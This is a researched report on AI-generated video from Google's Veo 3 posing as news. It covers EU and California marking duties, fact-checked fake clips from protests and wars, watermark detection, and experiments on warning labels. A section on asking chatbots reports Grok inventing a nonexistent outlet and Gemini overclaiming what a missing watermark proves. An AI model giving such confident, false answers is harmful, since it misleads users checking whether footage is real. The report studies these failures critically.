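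"Only" may be too strong, because the gap between Sora 2 and Veo 3 in the ADL's test suggests that a company can refuse far more hateful requests without withdrawing its model. But she may well be right that nothing milder would work for scenes any filmmaker might want, such as a riot or a burning building. Withdrawing the model would hurt the filmmakers and teachers Google had in mind when it released it.

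Experience with voluntary promises supports her call for binding rules. Before the 2024 elections, AI companies made commitments in Munich to protect elections from their products. Norden told Hendrix in 2026 that the website for the agreement seemed to have disappeared, and that he had seen no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping to it.

### Marking duties in force by December 2026

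Lawmakers have so far moved closer to Mitchell's remedy than to Smakman's. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides the work of marking between providers, the companies that supply an AI system, and deployers, the organisations or people who use one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the dates for both. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the first of those dates, as Norden noted.

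| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark on the output of systems new to the EU market | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| The same mark, for systems on the EU market before that date | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Clear label on deepfakes in the EU | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Metadata identifying images as AI-generated, in California | AI company | 2 August 2026 |

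Both EU deadlines for providers have therefore passed. A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

Providers must add a mark that software can read, but they don't have to add a logo, so Google could comply in Europe while letting users switch its logo off. The voluntary code of practice offers one way to demonstrate compliance. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking, and Google's combination of SynthID and C2PA metadata fits that description.

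Google signed the code in July 2026, one of about 190 organisations to do so by the end of that month, according to the European Commission. It also raised an objection in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, where Massin (2026) warned that a flood of overlapping labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get the context they need. The warning is fair for visible labels but hardly applies to marks that viewers never see.

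Visible labels are the deployer's responsibility. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of existing places and events as well as people, so a synthetic missile strike on Tel Aviv could qualify. But its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a broadcaster that aired such a clip would have to label it, while a private person who posted it as a prank generally would not. The code also takes account of lighter requirements for artistic and satirical work.

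Norden pointed out a different gap in California's rule, which does not require a company's mark to be readable by anyone else's software. He wanted either a common standard or tools that can read every company's marks.

The EU has adopted a rule much closer to Smakman's proposal, but for a different kind of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if their providers have not taken adequate steps to prevent it. The regulation's examples of such steps include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers. Since 2 December 2026, a company that breaks the ban has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. For a fabricated riot or air strike,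 Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark and in some cases a label, but does not require the model to refuse.

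## What happened when Veo clips circulated as news

Forecasts for Veo 3 varied widely in its first two weeks. TIME warned that a believable clip, posted with a misleading caption during a tense event, could fuel unrest or violence. Johnson expected a flood of slop, or low-quality AI-generated content, but not "a misinformation doomsday just yet". Nina Brown feared that people would gradually lose all trust in video. Later in June, in TIME's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025), she raised the seemingly opposite worry that people believe what they see "without investigation". Both worries can be right if people believe the clips that suit them and call the others fake.

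### From Los Angeles to Washington

An early case came that month, when thousands of people in Los Angeles County protested against immigration raids and President Trump sent in the National Guard. An AI-generated TikTok video showed a soldier named Bob filming himself on duty as he got ready to gas protesters. The National Guard's *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025) listed signs that it was fake, including a name tape reading "Bob", gibberish in place of "U.S. Army" and a burrito that he ate through his mask. TIME, citing the broadcaster France 24, reported that the video had over a million views and that thousands of commenters had thanked him for his service. The Guard named no tool, so the link to Veo 3 rests on Al Jazeera, which cited the clip as an example of the consequences of Google's early release.

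Other fakes that week did not involve AI. Senator Ted Cruz reposted a 2020 video of burning cars, and a photo of bricks supposedly left out for rioters came from a Malaysian building supplier.

The war between Israel and Iran, which began on 13 June, brought more Veo clips. Atkinson (2025), in *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, debunked one for the Australian news agency AAP. The clip showed an Iranian missile hitting the roof of an apartment block in Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv. Like TIME's Liverpool test, it added a false detail to a real event. A missile had struck a block there, but drone footage from the Israeli broadcaster Kan showed damage to one side and a nearly intact roof.

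Atkinson also traced footage of a wrecked Ben Gurion airport to an Instagram account that had posted it on 27 May, more than two weeks before the war. She did not link that clip to Veo, but no filter could have blocked the prompt for being about a current war, because the war hadn't started.

Three more clips appear in Abrar's *Videos made with Veo-3 circulate amid Iran-Israel Conflict claims*, a fact-check for the Bangladeshi organisation Dismislab. In one, which carries the logo of the news channel Somoy TV, a man in uniform begs Iran to stop and announces that Israel surrenders. Abrar did not find the clip on the channel's own pages. In another, a distressed man asks a reporter what happened, although she would be expected to ask him that.

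A fourth clip, which showed a crowd of Israelis chanting "Stop the war, Iran. We are sorry," circulated for longer. One post of it had over 100,000 views, according to the Indian news site The Quint. Factly reported in *AI-generated visuals created using Google's Veo tool are falsely shared* (2025) that other people had posted it as a protest in Los Angeles against American involvement in the war. Tariq (2025) was still debunking it for AAP on 22 August, in *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*.

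Veo clips about current events then began to circulate. In July, a clip showed a Mexican soldier with "MEXICIO" on his name badge offering help to flooded Texas. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows AI Mexican Soldier Saying 'We're Here to Help'* (2025) identified it by its small Veo watermark. When Israel bombed Damascus that month, a clip of a mushroom cloud over the city drew close to 135,000 views, according to EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* (2025). In August, as federal agents cleared homeless camps in Washington, DC, a Veo video with a newsreader's voiceover reached 146,000 views. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC* found the narration roughly accurate, though without specifics. Other clips, which 404 Media did not attribute to Veo, exaggerated the size of the camps and had up to nearly a million views.

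Some clips copied the form of news without referring to any event. In *How to spot AI-generated newscasts*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Ghaedi and Sidibe (2025) described a clip of a street interview. A reporter asks a British woman how she will vote, and she answers "Reform", a right-wing party. One commenter wondered how much "they paid her to say that" but assumed she was real, although the clip had a faint Veo mark in the corner.

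### The Iran war of 2026 and the midterms

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, synthetic footage of that war spread too. By then Veo had more competition. In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) consulted two detection tools, which indicated that a clip of Tel Aviv under bombardment probably came from OpenAI's Sora. Its creator had stated in the caption that it was made with AI, but the person who reposted it on X wrote "Israel is burning now" instead.

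In April, one X post with a video of a crying American soldier got 4.4 million views. Tuquero (2026), in *Does this video show a US soldier crying*, judged the video AI-generated but did not name the tool used. Her longer investigation for PolitiFact, *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found 11 accounts that mostly posted videos of crying soldiers and had 29.6 million views in total. Some of the videos still had watermarks, such as Veo's, but she did not work out how many of the views went to Veo clips. The platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact asked about them.

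The evidence on the US midterms of November 2026 covers what AI tools would make more than what voters watched. For instance, Norden did not link any circulating clip to Veo in his account of the Brennan Center's August study.

### What the view counts measure

View counts show how many times a clip played on someone's screen. They don't measure belief, because they include people who laughed at the clip or doubted it, and they leave out copies posted elsewhere. Comments are slightly better evidence of belief, but people who comment are not a representative sample of viewers, and some of those who thanked Bob may have been joking.

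The clearest evidence that viewers believed a clip comes from Malaysia. In June 2025 an elderly couple travelled more than 300 km from Kuala Lumpur to ride a cable car they had seen in a fake three-minute television report. According to Jasmine (2025), in *Elderly duo travel across Malaysia for cable car ride seen in clip*, a hotel worker told them it did not exist, and the woman asked why anyone would lie, since "There was even a reporter (in the video)". The story comes from the hotel worker's post on Threads, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1634* (2026) says only that Veo 3 "purportedly" generated the video. If the account is accurate, the invented reporter was a large part of why the couple believed the video.

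No case found so far links a Veo clip to an act of violence. This is only weak evidence against TIME's forecast, because fact-checkers investigate whether a clip is genuine and seldom look into what its viewers did next.

Johnson's forecast has held up best. Many of the accounts behind these clips posted about whatever was in the news and seem to have wanted followers or money. One of the fake soldiers PolitiFact covered, shivering in the snow, asks whether she has earned "your follow and your thumbs up yet". But the distinction between slop and misinformation has mattered less than Johnson's wording suggests, because an account that only wants clicks can still mislead people about a war.

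### Checking one clip, step by step

In mid-June 2025, an eight-second clip showed a television reporter in a yellow raincoat, supposedly in Mexico City, as a motorcyclist vanished into a flooded pothole behind her. "Oh. Another one is gone," she said in English. Hong Kong fact-checkers at Annie Lab explained how they traced the clip's origin in *AI video made with Google model confused internet users*.

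The fact-checkers began with the Veo logo in the bottom right corner, which was a good lead but not proof, since logos can be faked. They then ran a reverse image search. Google's "About this image" tab described the picture as "Made with Google AI" and indicated that it had only recently appeared online. Annie Lab warned that the method had failed to recognise some other AI-generated content.

One copy of the video showed a TikTok username that led to a self-described AI content producer, who had posted the clip on 13 June with a caption mentioning AI and Veo 3. Annie Lab could find no earlier post. Annie Lab, an early tester of Google's SynthID Detector, also ran a screen capture of the video through the tool, which found the invisible watermark. The logos on the reporter's microphone and raincoat also did not look authentic.

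The two results from Google may depend on the same signal, because "About this image" can draw on SynthID. The original post is independent evidence, and it also suggests how the confusion arose. The creator had disclosed the use of AI in a caption, which is easily lost when someone reposts a video. The copies still had the logo and the SynthID signal.

### Watermarks for checkers and for viewers

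The visible watermark gave trained checkers at AAP, Dismislab and Factly a quick lead, even though people were also sharing copies of the Bat Yam and Dismislab clips with the mark cropped or resized out of view. A checker can search for other copies until a marked one turns up, but someone scrolling through a feed sees only the copy in front of them.

The Damascus clips show roughly how much work SynthID saves. It identified four of them as made with Google AI. SynthID found no match for a fifth, which showed a missile hitting the Syrian defence ministry, so EBU Spotlight's checkers examined it frame by frame. They noticed that the building seemed to explode before the missile arrived, then compared its façade with real images of the ministry.

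Detection software that doesn't rely on watermarks can be less dependable once a clip has spread. Hive, one such tool, gave the chanting crowd clip a score of 99.8% when Factly checked it. But *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* put generated crisis videos through a simulation of what happens to clips on social media, and the average detection rate of five detector set-ups fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The researchers did not test SynthID under those conditions.

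The marks helped ordinary viewers much less. The Washington video had a visible Veo logo, but 404 Media's reporter had to scroll past many comments like "good job officers" to find anyone pointing out that it was fake. DW found people asking "Is this real?" under clearly marked clips, so they had either not noticed the mark or did not know it meant the clip was AI-generated. Television channels also put their logos in the corner, so a viewer who has never heard of Veo might take its logo for a broadcaster's.

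TikTok's AI label did not reliably help. One of the Damascus clips had both the label and the hashtag #RealFootage, and EBU Spotlight described the label as very small and often ignored. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) praised the label's consistent design but objected that TikTok also accepts a hashtag as disclosure, which viewers may not see unless they expand the description.

People who miss the watermark cannot rely on their eyes either. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers recognised 79% of clips generated from a picture as AI-made, but only 43% of those generated from text alone, which is worse than guessing. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), whose test clips included some from Veo 3, found that people who overrated their ability to spot AI video were more willing to share it. This is a correlation, and the study measured intentions to share, not actual posts.

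### Whether labels change belief

A deepfake may still influence people who see a warning label and believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the second, 275 people learned about a fictional official, John Carter, and most of them then watched a video in which he admits taking a bribe. Some saw a real video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a swapped face. A control group saw the real video with slot machine noise covering the confession.

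Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes). The average ratings were as follows.

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
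|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Confession inaudible | – | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%. The video still had some influence, even among participants who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional story and may have treated the video as part of the plot. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two later experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt.

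These warnings were sentences that participants read before watching. A pale logo in a corner would presumably have less effect. The experiments also used deepfakes in the strict sense, with one person confessing to something, and fake footage of a burning building might affect people differently.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people found items without a warning more credible because other items had one, even after the researchers explained the labelling policy. If the same holds for video, viewers who have learned to look for the Veo logo may put more trust in a clip if somebody has cropped the logo out or the clip's maker switched it off under Google's August 2026 setting.

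Some evidence suggests that AI labels change judgements of accuracy more than opinions. In an experiment with written texts about policies, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made the texts seem less accurate but had no significant effect on support for the policies.

### Asking a chatbot

Some viewers who suspect a clip is fake ask a chatbot. During the Los Angeles protests, many X users asked Grok, which correctly identified Cruz's old footage. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested chatbots this way for NewsGuard. They made 20 Sora videos of false claims, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked three chatbots both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video.

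Grok failed in 38 of 40 attempts (95%), ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Gemini in 31 (78%). Refusals to answer counted as failures because they leave the user no better informed. With the watermarks left on, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok failed 30% of the time. Grok once attributed a clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

The test bears only indirectly on Veo because it included no Veo videos. Gemini can check for SynthID, which Sora's videos did not have, and in all five further tests it recognised images from Google's Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard had removed the visible mark. Gemini would therefore probably do much better on Veo clips than on Sora's, but that would not help someone who asks Grok.

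Gemini's answers can also mislead when it finds no SynthID watermark. In March 2026, fact-checkers gave it a video of an American soldier while researching Lead Stories' *Videos Do NOT Show U.S. Military Saying 'God Bless America'* (2026). Gemini rightly judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but it also stated that the missing watermark "means" no Google tool had made it. That claim is too strong because a watermark can be lost.

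### Real footage called fake

A week after Veo 3 came out, people doubted a genuine video from Gaza, as Brown had feared would happen with real footage. The video showed a masked American contractor making a heart sign to a crowd of Palestinians waiting for food behind fences in Rafah. A post on X that called it AI-generated received 2.4 million views, according to TIME. NBC News' *The internet thinks this video from Gaza is AI* (2025) reported that a joint analysis with the cybersecurity company GetReal Security showed the video was authentic.

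The Daily Wire, the conservative outlet that had published the video of Gazans cheering at an aid site, complained in *Internet trolls convince themselves that video of Gazans cheering U.S. aid* that thousands of "anti-Israel accounts" had spread the accusation that it was fake. The outlet had received the video from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which ran the site and had an obvious interest in pictures of grateful crowds. It was reasonable to doubt what the scene represented but less reasonable to doubt that it had happened, though TIME soon used Veo 3 to generate much the same scene.

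Nothing suggests that the accusers had seen a Veo clip of Gaza, but knowing that such clips were possible may have been enough to prompt the accusation. DW later had to confirm that another video, of destruction in Gaza, was real after it had passed nine million views. The researcher Darren Linvill told CBS News that many people also assumed the photos California governor Gavin Newsom posted of National Guard troops were fake. He thought people on both the right and the left had become more willing to call things fake or staged. Grok and ChatGPT added to the confusion by suggesting that a genuine photo of those troops sleeping on floors came from Afghanistan in 2021.

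Linvill's remark and the warnings in University at Buffalo's *AI is intensifying a 'collapse' of trust online, experts say* (2026) are experts' impressions, not measurements of trust before and after Veo 3. *Synthetic Realities* gives a figure for a single point in time. Its viewers, who knew that some of the clips were fake, wrongly called 36% of the real ones AI-generated.

Clark and Lewandowsky's table shows that the general warning lowered belief in the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49 without making people any more likely to call the video fake. They seem to have become less willing to rely on video of any kind. Falsely claiming that the video was fake had a less consistent effect. In the second experiment it made people more likely to think the real video was a deepfake, but in the third, where a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, it made no significant difference.
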